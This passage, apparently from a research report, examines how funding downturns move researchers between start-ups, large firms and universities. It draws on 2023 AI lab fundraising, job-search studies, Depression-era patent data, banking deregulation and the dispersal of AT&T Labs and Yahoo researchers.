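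| Lab | Money raised or promised in 2023 | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion (January) | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | $300 million (March), $450 million (May), up to $4 billion (September), up to $2 billion (October) | Spark Capital led the May round; Amazon promised the September money and Google the October money |
| Inflection | $1.3 billion (June) | Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt, Reid Hoffman |
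| Mistral | $112 million (June), $415 million (December) | Andreessen Horowitz led the December round |

OpenAI's deal equals about 40% of the year's generative AI total. But without it, the field would still have raised about five times as much as in 2022, so the boom did not depend on one company.

Some of the headline sums overstate what the labs could spend on salaries. Inflection received part of its $1.3 billion as cloud computing credits. Google invested $500 million in Anthropic at first and agreed to invest another $1.5 billion over time.

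Even so, these labs could make very attractive offers. Mistral raised its first round four weeks after its founding. OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled during 2023, from $29 billion to $86 billion, according to The Decoder. That made its shares more attractive to job candidates than shares in an ordinary start-up, which might soon be worthless.

The labs were independent employers, but much of their money came from incumbents. Microsoft, Amazon and Google promised up to $16 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. A researcher who left Google for Anthropic that autumn reduced Google's share of researchers, even though Google was helping to fund Anthropic. As with EvolutionaryScale, the richest firms were funding some of the movement of researchers to other employers.

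### Why 2022–2023 was only a partial test

The downturn began for reasons that had little to do with AI. Tech Brew's article attributes it to economic uncertainty and higher US interest rates, which make risky investments less attractive. Gené Teare, an editor at Crunchbase, added that investors had invested so much in 2021 and early 2022 that they were now holding back. Neither explanation implies that investors had lost confidence in language models.

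Researchers who could build language models therefore had well-funded places to go outside the large firms. The labs known to have hired Llama authors were Mistral, Anthropic, Cohere (which raised $270 million in June 2023) and Thinking Machines Lab (which raised $2 billion in 2025). All four raised large sums in 2023 or later. Without willing investors, many of those authors would have had to stay at Meta, join another large firm, go to a university or do something else.

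Demand for AI workers in general fell. Job advertisements that asked for AI skills fell from 2.0% of all US postings in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, according to data that Stanford HAI obtained from Lightcast, a company that tracks job postings. Lightcast attributed the fall partly to large employers such as Amazon, which posted fewer jobs overall and a smaller share of technical ones. Generative AI was the only group of AI skills whose share of postings rose. Its share grew more than tenfold, but from almost nothing. Only 15,410 advertisements mentioned it in 2023, which was plenty for frontier researchers but far too few for other AI workers.

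Researchers' options also depended on where they lived. US companies received 89% of the money invested in generative AI in 2023. In China, private investment in AI as a whole fell by 44%. Companies in the European Union and the United Kingdom received about $740 million between them, and Mistral's two rounds were equal to roughly 70% of that. A language-model researcher in Paris could hope to join Mistral, but most European cities had no comparable company.

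The events of 2022–2023 are reasonable evidence about what happens when technology companies cut costs while investors remain keen on language models, but weak evidence about a crash in AI funding. In a crash, the labs that were hiring in 2023 would stop recruiting, and some would dismiss people or close.

Argo is a better guide to that situation than Meta, although it is only one company. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be in the position of Ford and Volkswagen, as backers who know the team and can make the first offers. If they behaved as the carmakers did, they would hire a substantial minority of the staff and give many of them more commercial work. They might do less, as Amazon did when it decided not to rescue Argo. The founders might also struggle to find a backer like SoftBank if investors were abandoning AI altogether rather than one branch of it.

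A fall in AI funding need not hit every lab equally, however. AI Impacts (2023), a research project on the future of AI, estimated from Crunchbase data that AI companies raised $87 billion in 2021 but were raising only $37 billion a year between July 2022 and March 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than a third of the money raised in that later period. Stanford HAI's deal counts show a similar pattern. The number of AI rounds worth between $100 million and $500 million fell from 187 in 2022 to 120 in 2023, while the number of larger rounds rose from 13 to 16. If investors again concentrated their money on a few favoured companies in a future crash, researchers from weaker labs might gather at one or two externally funded labs instead of at the incumbents.

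## Do job seekers avoid start-ups in a downturn?

After Argo AI closed, SoftBank's money allowed some of Argo's engineers to join another start-up. But economists have reasonable arguments both for and against the idea that many people want such a job in a downturn.

Downturns could push people towards start-ups. Someone who has just lost a job has no salary to give up, and poor prospects at large firms make small ones look better. But downturns could also make people more cautious, because start-ups are more likely to fail when money is short, and their employees would then have to look for work in a bad market.

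Some invented figures show how both arguments can be right. Suppose a researcher can earn $170,000 a year in a steady job or join a start-up that has an even chance of success. The researcher will earn $300,000 a year if the start-up succeeds, and $100,000 in another job if it fails. On average, joining the start-up is worth 0.5 × $300,000 + 0.5 × $100,000 = $200,000 a year, so it is better than the steady job. In a downturn, the chance of success might fall to 40%, and pay in the other job to $60,000. The average is then 0.4 × $300,000 + 0.6 × $60,000 = $156,000, so the steady job is better. But the start-up is still the better choice for a colleague who has lost the steady job and whose best other offer is $120,000.

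If start-ups hire fewer people in a recession, it could be because fewer people apply or because the start-ups have less money to pay them. Hiring figures can't show which effect is larger.

### Job searches before and after March 2020

*Flight to Safety* (Bernstein, Townsend and Xu, 2024) gets round this problem with data from AngelList Talent, the largest recruitment site for start-ups and other private companies. The site records each user's searches and applications and how companies respond, so the researchers could see what people were looking for regardless of which jobs were on offer. The working paper (Bernstein, Townsend and Xu, 2020) covers 178,793 users in the United States, mostly between early February and mid-May 2020.

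Users of the site can filter jobs by company size. The researchers compared each person's searches before and after 13 March 2020, when the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19. In their model, the logarithm of the company size a person searches for equals a constant for that person, plus an amount β after 13 March. The constant accounts for everything fixed about the person, so a change in who was using the site can't produce β. They estimated β at 0.254, which means that the same person searched for companies about 29% larger after that date (e^0.254 ≈ 1.29). People also became 20% more likely to search for companies with more than 500 employees.

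Job seekers became less demanding in other ways. They were 28% more likely to search for contract work, looked at more kinds of role and more locations, and lowered their minimum salary by about 2%. They seem to have been willing to give up some pay and choice for a safer employer.

Applications shifted much less than searches did. The same person applied to companies that were 8% larger, and was 16% more likely to apply to one that had reached its series B, usually the second big round of venture funding. The typical application went to a company with about 26 employees, so 8% is only about two more people. Most of these applicants were choosing slightly bigger start-ups rather than large companies like Google. But the site probably misses many of the people who gave up on start-ups altogether, because they would have looked for work elsewhere. Applications per job at the same company did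 fall by 14%.

The strongest candidates shifted most toward larger companies. Those with above-average experience applied to companies 14% larger than before, while the change for the rest was about 2% and could have been due to chance. Candidates with high AngelList quality scores, which are based on education, skills and experience, behaved much like the experienced ones.

To find out how this affected employers, Bernstein and colleagues followed individual job advertisements through the start of the pandemic. They compared each advertisement with itself before and after, so a change in the jobs companies offered couldn't explain any difference.

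| Change after 13 March 2020, same job advertisement | Companies with up to 50 employees | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | −16.5% | +1.5% |
| Applications from more experienced people | −18.0% | +6.0% |
| Applications from less experienced people | 0% | −2.1% |
| Requests to talk to an applicant | −43% | 0% |

None of the changes at the larger companies is statistically distinguishable from zero. At the small ones, nearly all of the fall came from people with more experience. For the same job, the average quality score of applicants to small companies dropped by 7.4%, and their average experience by 3.5%. There was no wave of newly unemployed applicants to make up for the loss.

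AngelList does not record who gets hired, so the closest measure is how often a company asked to talk to an applicant, shown in the last row of the table. Companies do this for about 7% of applications, and it must happen before any interview or offer. Small companies made far fewer of these requests, but the applicants they picked were no weaker than before, relative to those picked by larger companies. Schaffer (2021), in *An exodus in the labor force*, concludes that start-ups would rather suspend recruitment than hire someone they did not want.

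A shortage of money could also explain part of the fall in start-ups' requests to talk to applicants. Those requests fell by 43%, while applications from experienced people fell by 18%, and a lack of good candidates alone would not easily produce such a large gap. Bernstein and colleagues counted only advertisements that the company was still answering, which excludes abandoned ones. But a start-up that had planned to hire three engineers and could now afford only one might keep answering too. The evidence that able people applied elsewhere is therefore stronger than the evidence that start-ups cut back for that reason.

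### Why COVID-19 makes a good test

Most recessions build slowly, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other changes. US consumer confidence took 18 months to fall from its peak to its lowest point in the dotcom crash and 19 months in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In 2020 it took two to three months. That speed let Bernstein and colleagues compare people's behaviour a few weeks apart, when little else had time to change. The pandemic also came from outside the economy, so it can't have been a response to existing problems at start-ups.

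The researchers found little support for other explanations. Nothing similar happened around 13 March 2019, so the shift was not seasonal. To test whether remote work had put distant large companies within reach, the researchers counted only jobs in the applicant's own area, and the results were much the same. Small companies on the site were also more likely than large ones to offer remote work. The results held without California and Massachusetts, so they did not depend on the main technology centres.

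Bernstein and colleagues argue that an ordinary recession would drive people away from start-ups at least as strongly as the 2020 downturn did. Confidence fell by 29–35% in 2020, compared with 40–77% in the financial crisis, and it recovered sooner. The government also gave workers unusual amounts of support. This is a fair argument about recessions in general, but in the spring of 2020 job seekers had no particular reason to think that large technology companies were in trouble. In an AI funding crash, investors might punish the incumbents that had spent the most on AI, and some of those companies might freeze hiring, as Meta did in 2022. The AngelList data show where people would like to work, which matters less if those employers have stopped hiring.

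### Would a frontier researcher behave the same way?

The applicants in this study were mostly early in their careers, with 4.2 years of experience on average, and those who set a minimum salary asked for about $66,000. A frontier researcher may never need to answer a job advertisement, because employers approach them, as Zuckerberg did when he wrote to researchers at Google DeepMind.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest strong candidates left start-ups in greater numbers because they had better alternatives, often at established companies. Frontier researchers have the best alternatives, so they would probably be especially quick to leave a risky employer.

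But they also have less to fear if a start-up fails, because someone else will probably hire them. Suppose the researcher in the invented example could still earn $100,000 after a failure, even in a downturn. The start-up would then be worth 0.4 × $300,000 + 0.6 × $100,000 = $180,000 a year, still more than the steady job. The study cannot show which effect would be stronger for frontier researchers, because it does not identify which people in it, if any, are frontier researchers.

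The study classes companies as risky or established by whether they have passed 50 employees or the series B round. OpenAI and Anthropic passed both long ago, so they count as established. A researcher who left a new lab of 30 people for Anthropic would be moving to a safer employer by this definition, as would one who left for Alphabet. The results are therefore better evidence on whether a young lab could recruit during a crash than on whether researchers would leave OpenAI for Google.

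A young lab could keep its applicants by offering more. Bernstein and colleagues say start-ups may be unable to do this in a downturn because they have less cash and their shares are worth less to job seekers who expect them to fail. A lab that had raised a very large round just before the crash would at least have the cash, and might go on hiring as usual for a year or two.

### Who leaves a company in trouble?

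Large, old companies can also run out of money, and job seekers notice when they do. Brown and Matsa (2012), in *Boarding a Sinking Ship*, studied responses to job advertisements from major financial firms during the Great Recession. They first checked whether job seekers know which employers are in trouble, and found that survey answers matched the firms' accounts and the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a firm fails to repay its debts and so cost more when that looks likely.

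When an employer's finances got worse, it received fewer applications, and from lower-quality applicants. The effect was particularly clear for jobs that required a college education and in places where unemployed people got little support. The measure of quality is fairly rough because the researchers often had to infer it from an applicant's ZIP code.

The applicants had good reason to be careful. NBER's *Job Applications to Distressed Firms*, a summary of the study, notes that average employment at a company falls by 27% in the two years around a bond default, and by at least half around a bankruptcy filing. These firms were among the largest in their industry, so size alone did not reassure applicants. Job seekers want an employer that will still be able to pay them. That usually favours incumbents over start-ups, but it could also favour a lab with several years of cash over an incumbent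 that is cutting costs.

It isn't obvious whether the most able employees of a failing company will leave first. They can find other jobs easily, but that also makes it less risky for them to stay and see whether the company recovers. Baghai, Silva and colleagues answered this question for Sweden in *Talent in Distressed Firms* (2021), using records of 2,448 firms that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011.

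Sweden is a good place to study this because for decades it required men to take a military enlistment test at about age 18. The test measured reasoning, and a psychologist interviewed each man to assess traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Baghai and colleagues added the two scores and defined *top talent* as the highest-scoring 5% of men in each firm. The median firm had 18 employees, so its top talent was often one person.

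The study matched each bankrupt firm with a similar surviving firm in the same industry. It used difference-in-differences to compare how departures changed at the two firms from the fourth and fifth years before the bankruptcy to the last three. As bankruptcy approached, a worker's chance of leaving in a given year rose by 6.7 percentage points. For top talent, it rose by 4.2 points more than for other workers.

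The paper describes top talent as about 65% more likely to leave. That figure, roughly 4.2 divided by 6.7, compares the extra departures of the most skilled workers with the average increase in departures. Because about 19% of workers in the sample left in any given year anyway, the gap in the overall chance of leaving was much smaller than 65%. The most skilled still left at a higher rate, but the gap shrank to 2.0 points when the researchers compared people only with colleagues at the same firm in the same year.

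They seem to have left by choice. The count of departures excludes anyone who later claimed unemployment benefits. Swedish law also requires firms with at least 11 employees to dismiss the newest staff first, so people who leave before newer colleagues have probably resigned. Among those who left, top talent was about 3 percentage points more likely to have gone before newer colleagues. The failing firms did not make up the loss, because they kept hiring skilled people at about the same rate as before.

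Baghai and colleagues then asked whether people left because of a firm's debts or because its business was poor. They studied exporters whose foreign sales lost value when the Swedish krona rose. The most skilled workers left after such a shock only if the firm had borrowed heavily. Two firms with equally poor sales could therefore differ greatly in how well they kept their best people, depending on whether they had funded their growth with debt.

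An externally funded lab resembles the indebted exporter, although it depends on investors rather than lenders. In a bad year it could lose its best researchers well before it closed, while Alphabet could have an equally bad year without losing anyone. This is only an analogy, because the Swedish firms were mostly small companies in fields such as manufacturing, construction and commerce.

### People who found companies because of a downturn

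Some people who leave a struggling company don't want a safer one. In *Destructive Creation at Work*, Babina (2020) used Census records that link workers to employers to follow employees of publicly traded US companies through industry slumps. An industry was in a slump if, over two years, its sales fell and its shares lost more than 30% of their value.

When an industry slumps, every company in it suffers, but those with heavy debts suffer more because they still have to pay their lenders. Babina compared companies with more and less debt before and after the slump began. On average, about 1.5% of a workplace's employees joined the founding team of a new company within three years. Babina counted the five best-paid people at a company less than three years old as its founding team. After a slump began, one standard deviation more debt (about 21.5% of the company's assets) raised the rate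 by 21%, to roughly 1.8%.

That is only about three extra people in every thousand, and they were mainly people who earned more than most of their colleagues. The effect was stronger in high-technology and service industries, and there was none in manufacturing and retail. The companies these people started added more jobs over the next five years than other companies started by people from public firms. Together, the new companies created about a third as many jobs as the indebted firms lost.

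Babina argues that the increase occurs because a company short of money has to abandon some good projects, and the people who worked on them take the ideas elsewhere. Two results support this. The increase was larger for start-ups in the employer's own line of business, and it was concentrated in states whose courts are reluctant to enforce *noncompete agreements*, contracts that stop former employees from competing with an employer for a year or two. The data exclude California, where most such agreements are void, so they may understate the effect in the state that matters most for AI.

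Babina found no significant increase in moves to other established companies, which seems to contradict the flight to safety. The most likely reason is that the whole industry was in trouble. An engineer at a struggling chipmaker could not easily move to a rival if the rival's sales had collapsed too. The Swedish study instead compared failing firms with healthy ones in the same industry, so many people who left could probably find a similar job nearby.

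Recessions can also lead new graduates to start companies. In *Forced Entrepreneurs*, Hacamo and Kleiner (2022) analysed the employment histories of 640,000 US workers and found that people who finished college when unemployment was high were more likely to start a company than those who finished when it was low. Their companies were also more likely to survive, innovate and attract venture capital than those of people who had become founders by choice.

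This is surprising, because one would expect people with no better option to start worse companies. Hacamo and Kleiner explain that weak labour markets do the most harm to people who would otherwise have earned the most. In a good year, they take well-paid jobs instead of starting companies. A hiring freeze would affect new AI PhDs in much the same way as a weak labour market.

More recent evidence from Canada is less encouraging. *Aiming Low* (d'Astous, Garané and Scholnick, 2025) used tax records that distinguish people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs from people who resigned. Layoffs made people more likely to start a business. Compared with similar businesses whose founders had not lost a job, the incorporated companies they started did worse, but the simpler, unincorporated businesses did better.

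d'Astous and colleagues think that founders' resources explain the difference between these studies. Incorporated companies tend to need more money and skill, and someone who has just lost a job unexpectedly may be short of both. Babina's founders were well-paid staff, and Hacamo and Kleiner's were graduates of elite colleges. Contacts helped too. Laid-off Canadians who had worked alongside people with businesses of their own did better when they set up incorporated companies, whereas a high rank at the old employer made no difference.

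By these standards, frontier researchers would make strong founders. Many are highly paid, and many have former colleagues who started labs such as Anthropic or Mistral. But a lab that trains its own large models needs far more money than almost any company in these studies. The typical new company in Babina's data had 11 employees in its first year.

### Why able people leave, and where they go

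These findings fit together once leaving an employer and choosing the next one are treated as separate steps. Financial trouble gives able people a reason to leave any company, whether it is a small Swedish manufacturer or a large American technology firm. Their destination then depends on who is hiring and on what investors will pay for. (Unvested equity and visas can also stop people from leaving in the first place.)

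The cases from 2022–2023 follow this pattern. Investors were eager to fund language models when researchers became unhappy at Meta, so many of the people who had built Llama went to start-ups. Argo's engineers lost their jobs when self-driving cars were out of favour with investors, and the two carmakers hired far more of them than the founders' new company did. The engineers had fewer start-ups to choose from, so they may have been no more cautious than the Llama researchers.

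A crash would also make it harder for people to fund a new company themselves. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and colleagues (2023) found that when the shares held by moderately wealthy Norwegian households rose 20% in value, those households became about 25% more likely to start a firm. The effect was concentrated in years when the Norwegian stock market did well. If losses work the same way in reverse, a fall in share prices would discourage people from starting companies just as layoffs gave more of them a reason to do so. The richest frontier researchers could probably still fund a start-up themselves, but their savings would not pay for a large training run.

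So people who start companies during an AI crash would probably choose ones that need little money. An engineer can build a product on top of an existing model with ten colleagues and a small investment, as Meijer planned to do when he left Meta. A frontier researcher who did the same would count towards scattering, but would no longer be training frontier models. Researchers who wanted to keep training them would need an employer that could still afford the compute.

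## Did earlier financial crises move inventors into large firms?

American inventors in the 1930s also had to decide whether to keep working for themselves after their backers ran short of money. In the 1920s, most US patents went to independent inventors. They paid for projects from savings or persuaded rich neighbours to invest, then sold or licensed their patents or started businesses. From the 1920s to the 1930s, independent inventors' patents fell from 227,000 to 133,000, while firms' patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000.

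In *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022) asked how much the Great Depression contributed to this shift. (Babina also wrote the study of industry slumps described above, but this is a different Bernstein from the one who studied AngelList.) They found that patenting fell in nearly all fields at about the same time, around the start of the Depression. The usual explanation for the shift is that inventions were becoming more complicated and expensive, which favoured companies with large budgets and specialised teams. If that were the whole explanation, patenting should have fallen at different times in different fields.

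### Patents, census records and closed banks

Babina and colleagues collected about nine million US patents and focused on the 1.4 million that American inventors and firms filed between 1910 and 1949. They counted a patent as independent if an individual, rather than a company, owned it when the patent office granted it. They then matched the names and home counties on the patents to census records from 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940. They found a unique match for about 65% of inventors and could follow some from one census to the next.

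To measure how badly the Depression had hit each place, they classed a county as hard-hit if at least one of its banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, which happened in 71% of counties. Banks rarely lent to inventors, but bankers knew both the inventors and the local people with money, and introduced them to each other. Most of the investors lived nearby. Among the early backers of about a hundred young technology companies that planned to sell shares in Illinois between 1919 and 1924, two-thirds of those whose homes are known lived in the same city as the company. When a county's banks closed, its inventors probably lost both their investors and the bankers who introduced them.

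The study uses difference-in-differences to compare counties within the same state. In the model, the logarithm of one plus a county's patents in a decade (adding one allows for zeros) equals a constant for the county, plus a constant for its state in that decade, plus β if the county was hard-hit and the decade began in 1930 or later. The county constant serves the same purpose as the constant for each person in the AngelList study, and the state constant accounts for anything that affected a whole state in that decade, such as a new law. So β measures the difference between the change in patenting in hard-hit counties and the change in other counties of the same state.

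For independent inventors, β was −0.127. Babina and colleagues describe this as a 13% greater fall, though the exact conversion gives 12%. Suppose two counties in the same state each produced 100 independent patents in the 1920s, and the one whose banks stayed open produced 80 in the 1930s. The estimate implies that the hard-hit county would have produced about 70.

Before 1930, independent patenting followed the same trend in both groups of counties. The gap opened between 1930 and 1934 and was still there in the 1990s. A lack of money during the Depression can't directly explain why there were still fewer independent inventors two generations later. Babina and colleagues suggest that the crisis broke up local networks of inventors and investors, which never recovered because companies had a growing advantage by then.

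### Which inventors and firms gained

Firms as a whole patented about as much in hard-hit counties as elsewhere. But large established firms filed 6.4% more patents, small established firms showed no change, and firms with no earlier patents filed 3.4% fewer, although this last result is only marginally significant.

A "large" firm here is any firm with at least three patents in an earlier decade, so the category includes companies far smaller than General Electric. Babina and colleagues found that most of the increase came from firms with many inventors rather than from small companies that happened to patent a lot. The result shows that inventors moved to bigger employers, but not that they became concentrated in a few firms. The estimate could be the same if independent inventors had spread evenly across a thousand companies.

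The census records allowed the researchers to split the results by the age and experience of the inventor:

| Inventors | Independent patents | Patents at large established firms |
|---|---|---|
| All | −12.7% | +6.4% |
| Younger half | −15.8% | +7.4% |
| Older half | −6.8% | +5.2% |
| No earlier patent | −13.4% | +5.9% |
| At least one earlier patent | −7.1% | +4.9% |

Independent invention clearly fell most among young and inexperienced inventors, who had smaller savings and no reputation to show an investor. Babina and colleagues also emphasise that the same groups gained the most at large firms, but the evidence for this is weaker because the gaps in the right-hand column are only one or two percentage points, and each figure has a standard error of about two points.

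Following individuals gives more direct evidence. Among 5,295 people who had mainly patented independently in the 1920s and were still patenting in the 1930s, those who lived where bank trouble was worse than the median were 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points more likely to patent mainly for a firm in the 1930s. About half the sample lived in such places, so this is roughly 60 extra people. There was no similar difference in earlier decades, so the crisis is a plausible cause, but the effect is small.

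The true effect may have been larger, because the sample leaves out anyone who stopped patenting. It also leaves out young people who would have become independent inventors in better times but took a company job from the start. A crisis can change where researchers work even if few of them change employers, because newcomers make different choices.

Inventors in hard-hit counties were no more likely to move away than inventors elsewhere, so many who stopped working independently probably found work at a nearby company.

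Some of the biggest centres of invention followed the national pattern. In Cleveland's county, independent patents fell by 30% in the 1930s while firms' patents rose by 14%. In Chicago, which had the highest rate of bank failures of any American city, independent patents fell by 47% and firms' patents by only 9%. But in San Mateo County, California, now part of Silicon Valley, independent patents rose by 21%, perhaps because Bank of America had a strong presence there and the county suffered much less financial disruption.

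### Fewer patents but better ones

The hard-hit counties lost mostly minor inventions. The average number of later patents citing each of their independent patents rose about 14% relative to other counties, so total citations hardly changed even though the number of patents fell. This is probably because investors who still had money became choosier, and people with very good ideas could usually still find backing. But citations are only a rough measure of quality, and they can't measure the value of inventions that were never made.

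Frontier researchers resemble the experienced inventors with good ideas more than the newcomers. If investors behaved the same way in an AI crash, a well-known researcher might still raise money for a lab when an unknown one could not.

### Was the Depression really the cause?

Babina and colleagues tried several other measures of how badly the Depression hit each county. Independent patenting fell by about 13% more in counties where farmland lost the most value than elsewhere, almost exactly the figure for bank suspensions. It did not fall more in counties where unemployment was high or shop sales had collapsed. This suggests that independent inventors lacked investment rather than customers, since they raised money locally but could sell their patents across a region or the whole country. The unemployment figures are a poor test, however, because they date from 1937, four years after the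 worst of the crisis.

The researchers later became more cautious about claiming causation. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the paper, stated that local distress "caused" the decline. In 2022, they wrote that local disruptions "predict" it, and acknowledged that financial and economic trouble were too closely linked to separate fully.

The method also can't show how much the Depression changed the country as a whole, because it compares hard-hit counties with others in the same state. A 6.4% relative increase at large firms is compatible with a fall everywhere, as long as the fall was smaller in the hard-hit counties. Companies were already gaining on independent inventors before 1929, so the crisis probably sped up an existing change. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* (2022), Mezzanotti warned that the results were not a "recipe" for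 the next crisis.

### Large firms that needed outside money

Most established companies of the time paid for research from their own earnings, so a local banking crisis could leave them unharmed. But some also needed banks or investors. Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did bank distress stifle innovation during the Great Depression?*, studied firms rather than individual inventors and found that firms in places with more bank trouble produced fewer and less important patents. The relationship was strongest for firms that did research in capital-intensive industries, which require heavy spending on plant and equipment.

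The damage to the country as a whole was limited, partly because enough research-heavy firms happened to be in counties with less bank trouble or in industries that needed less capital.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that large firms in hard-hit counties patented more. The results may differ because Nanda and Nicholas concentrated on companies with research laboratories, whereas Babina and colleagues included companies without them. Both results are consistent with the idea that a firm's size protects its researchers only if the firm can pay them without outside funding.

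Independent inventors show a similar pattern. Up to the 1990s, their patents in hard-hit counties fell by about 19% in technologies linked to industries that relied heavily on outside finance, and by about 13% in others. The fall was roughly twice as large for people who invented alone as for those who worked in teams. A frontier AI lab that had to sell shares to pay for chips would have been among the more exposed because of its reliance on outside finance, although its researchers work in teams, which were less affected.

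### When small firms lost their bankers

The Depression study is mainly about people who worked for themselves. Most AI researchers are employees, so a closer comparison is with inventors at small companies that lose access to funding. *The Real Effects of Lending Relationships on Innovative Firms and Inventor Mobility* (Hombert and Matray, 2017) uses the history of American banking law to study such inventors.

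Until the 1970s, most states restricted where banks could open branches, so many towns relied on a small local bank. Between 1970 and 1997, 39 states relaxed these rules in up to three steps. They let one company own several banks, then let banks acquire branches by buying other banks, and finally let them open new branches wherever they liked.

Earlier research found that more competition between banks helped the average firm, but Hombert and Matray expected deregulation to hurt small innovative firms. These firms often have little that a bank can seize if they fail to repay, so to get a loan they need a banker who knows the managers and understands the project. Large banks deal with customers more impersonally, and a bank with many competitors has less reason to spend years getting to know a customer who might leave. Hombert and Matray expected large firms to be mostly unharmed because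 they could raise money nationally.

The study compared each state before and after a change in its law with states that had not changed theirs at the time. Each step cut the number of firms filing patents by about 7%, so a state that took all three steps lost slightly more than 20% of them. The decline began three or four years after the change. Small firms filed 8.5% fewer patents after each step, while the change at large firms was too small to distinguish from chance.

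Hombert and Matray followed about 232,000 inventors who filed patents more than once between 1975 and 1998. They recorded a move whenever two successive patents by the same person belonged to different companies.

| After each step of deregulation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Chance of leaving a small firm for another in the same state | +3.9 percentage points (usual rate for all inventors: 13%) |
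| Chance of leaving a large firm for another in the same state | No significant change |
| Size of the new employer relative to the old one, for people who moved within the state | +7.8 percentage points |
| Chance of moving to a firm in another state | +0.95 percentage points (usual rate: 2.5%) |

Inventors early in their careers and those who had filed many patents a year were more likely than others to move to larger employers. Both groups were also especially likely to leave the state if they worked for a small firm. The study is better evidence than the Depression study that a shortage of money moves researchers from small firms to large ones, because it follows individuals between named employers. However, the larger firms did not file measurably more patents as a result.

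In the Depression, the least experienced inventors were hurt most, whereas here the most productive people were especially likely to move to larger firms. These results need not conflict. Independent inventors with strong records could stay independent by persuading investors to keep funding them. Employees can't fix their employer's finances that way, but a strong record makes it easy to get a job elsewhere. In an AI crash, a famous founder might therefore keep a lab open while its best employees left for richer companies.

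States with many small firms deregulated earlier and states where small banks were strong deregulated later, so the timing of these reforms was not random. But recent growth in patenting did not predict when a state would deregulate, and inventors had not begun leaving small firms before the law changed.

Researchers also disagree about why deregulation hurt innovation. Chava and colleagues argued that it weakened competition between banks, while Hombert and Matray argued that it increased competition. Hombert and Matray replied that the damage was greatest where a few banks had dominated, which is where new competition would have made the most difference. In both accounts, innovative firms found it harder to borrow, so the result for inventors is similar.

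The study still misses anyone who left a small firm and never patented again, such as someone who became a teacher, a manager or a consultant. Its results therefore probably understate how much inventors scattered.

### AT&T Labs after the dot-com crash

Large firms were the safe place to go in both of these studies, but not when the dot-com bubble burst. US technology firms laid off 560,000 people between January 2001 and December 2002, according to industry association figures reported by Datamation, and some of the oldest companies were in the worst trouble.

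AT&T Labs was one of the best places in the world to do AI research in the late 1990s. AT&T had set it up after splitting off its equipment business, Lucent, which kept the Bell Labs name and most of the physicists. AT&T kept many of the computer scientists and mathematicians. Michael Kearns, who ran a group of about 15 AI researchers there from 1997 to 2001, later called it "the single strongest AI/ML group in the world" or close to it.

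Then AT&T lost heavily on cable television and wireless. It cut its research and development budget from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002, according to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004). In January 2002, it dismissed about 200 scientists, nearly half of its core research staff.

More people then left by choice, partly because of the layoffs, as happened at Meta 20 years later. Avi Rubin, a security researcher, decided to go when AT&T laid off a colleague. Peter Shor, who had shown how a quantum computer could break common forms of encryption, said he felt so isolated after the other departures that he had to leave. Management also wanted results within two years, whereas most projects had once had eight to ten, and some researchers had to pay their own way to conferences.

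Lucent could hardly hire these inventors, because it was halving its own workforce (Physics Today, 2001). A physicist who had worked at Bell Labs for 41 years described most of the laboratory as "severely weakened".

Of the 14 AT&T researchers whose new positions the Star-Ledger reported, 11 had joined universities, including Shor at MIT, Rubin at Johns Hopkins and Kearns at the University of Pennsylvania. Of the other three, one joined the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, one joined a defence research institute and one founded a research firm. One of the 14 had left in 1999, before the crash. These were prominent scientists, and reporters can find professors easily, so the list probably exaggerates the share who became academics. But Kearns gave a similar account of AI talent, writing to the newspaper's reporter in 2005 that it was now "largely in academia and geographically dispersed".

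There is little evidence that Google, then a young company with growing revenue, hired the researchers whom the old laboratories could no longer afford. The Star-Ledger mentions Google once as a destination but names nobody who went there. Linderman (2020), in *AT&T Research*, a post to a mailing list on computing history, called AT&T's research cuts "God's gift to google, as we have said in the past". But he was joking in response to a new round of cuts in 2020, and his remark doesn't show how many people Google hired after the dot-com crash.

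Yahoo is a better documented example of a young company gaining from the old laboratories. Ron Brachman, who had started the AI group at AT&T, left for DARPA in 2002. By October 2005, he was about to lead a new Yahoo laboratory in New York. Kearns put Yahoo's planned research budget at about $100 million a year, roughly the same as AT&T Labs' budget in its best years. So at least one researcher moved from an old incumbent to the government and, about three years later, to a richer young company.

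### Yahoo's researchers in 2012

Seven years later, after Yahoo's head of research left and the company announced layoffs, many of its researchers accepted job offers they had already received. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher at Yahoo's New York laboratory, wrote in Communications of the ACM about the search for new jobs. Microsoft created a laboratory in the city at short notice, and Langford and a significant fraction of his colleagues joined it. Another researcher took a job at LinkedIn.

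Langford contrasted this with AT&T, whose machine-learning group had taken "many months to disperse". He thought demand explained the difference. By 2012, start-ups, large companies, government laboratories and universities all wanted experienced machine-learning researchers.

Both cases began with an established company cutting research, but they had opposite results. In 2002, most of the industry was short of money, and AT&T's AI researchers scattered, largely into universities. In 2012, only Yahoo was in serious trouble, and a single incumbent hired much of one Yahoo laboratory. A crash in AI funding could resemble either case, depending on whether the largest companies still had enough money and confidence to hire. But these are only two laboratories, and other differences between them may also have mattered.

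### What carries over to AI

In the 1930s and again after banking deregulation, researchers moved from work that depended on outside investors or lenders to firms that could fund themselves. Externally funded labs are in the weaker position today. Babina and colleagues argue that the independent inventors of the 1920s had much in common with modern start-ups, because both relied on early investors and hoped to build a business or sell their ideas to an established one.

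The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to AI. An inventor in 1935 could keep working in a garage, and a patent cost only about $500 in 2005 prices. This may be one reason independent patenting fell by only 13% more in hard-hit counties. A frontier researcher can't train a large model that way, so losing investors would make it much harder to continue alone.

The historical estimates compare places that suffered more with places that suffered less. AI labs in different cities and countries often share the same investors, so a crash might hit all of them at the same time and leave no unharmed group for comparison. Applied to AI labs, an estimate based on neighbouring counties could therefore be far too small or too large. The job market for AI researchers also covers a much wider area. Inventors in hard-hit counties mostly stayed where they were, while a researcher in Paris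 can consider jobs in London or San Francisco.

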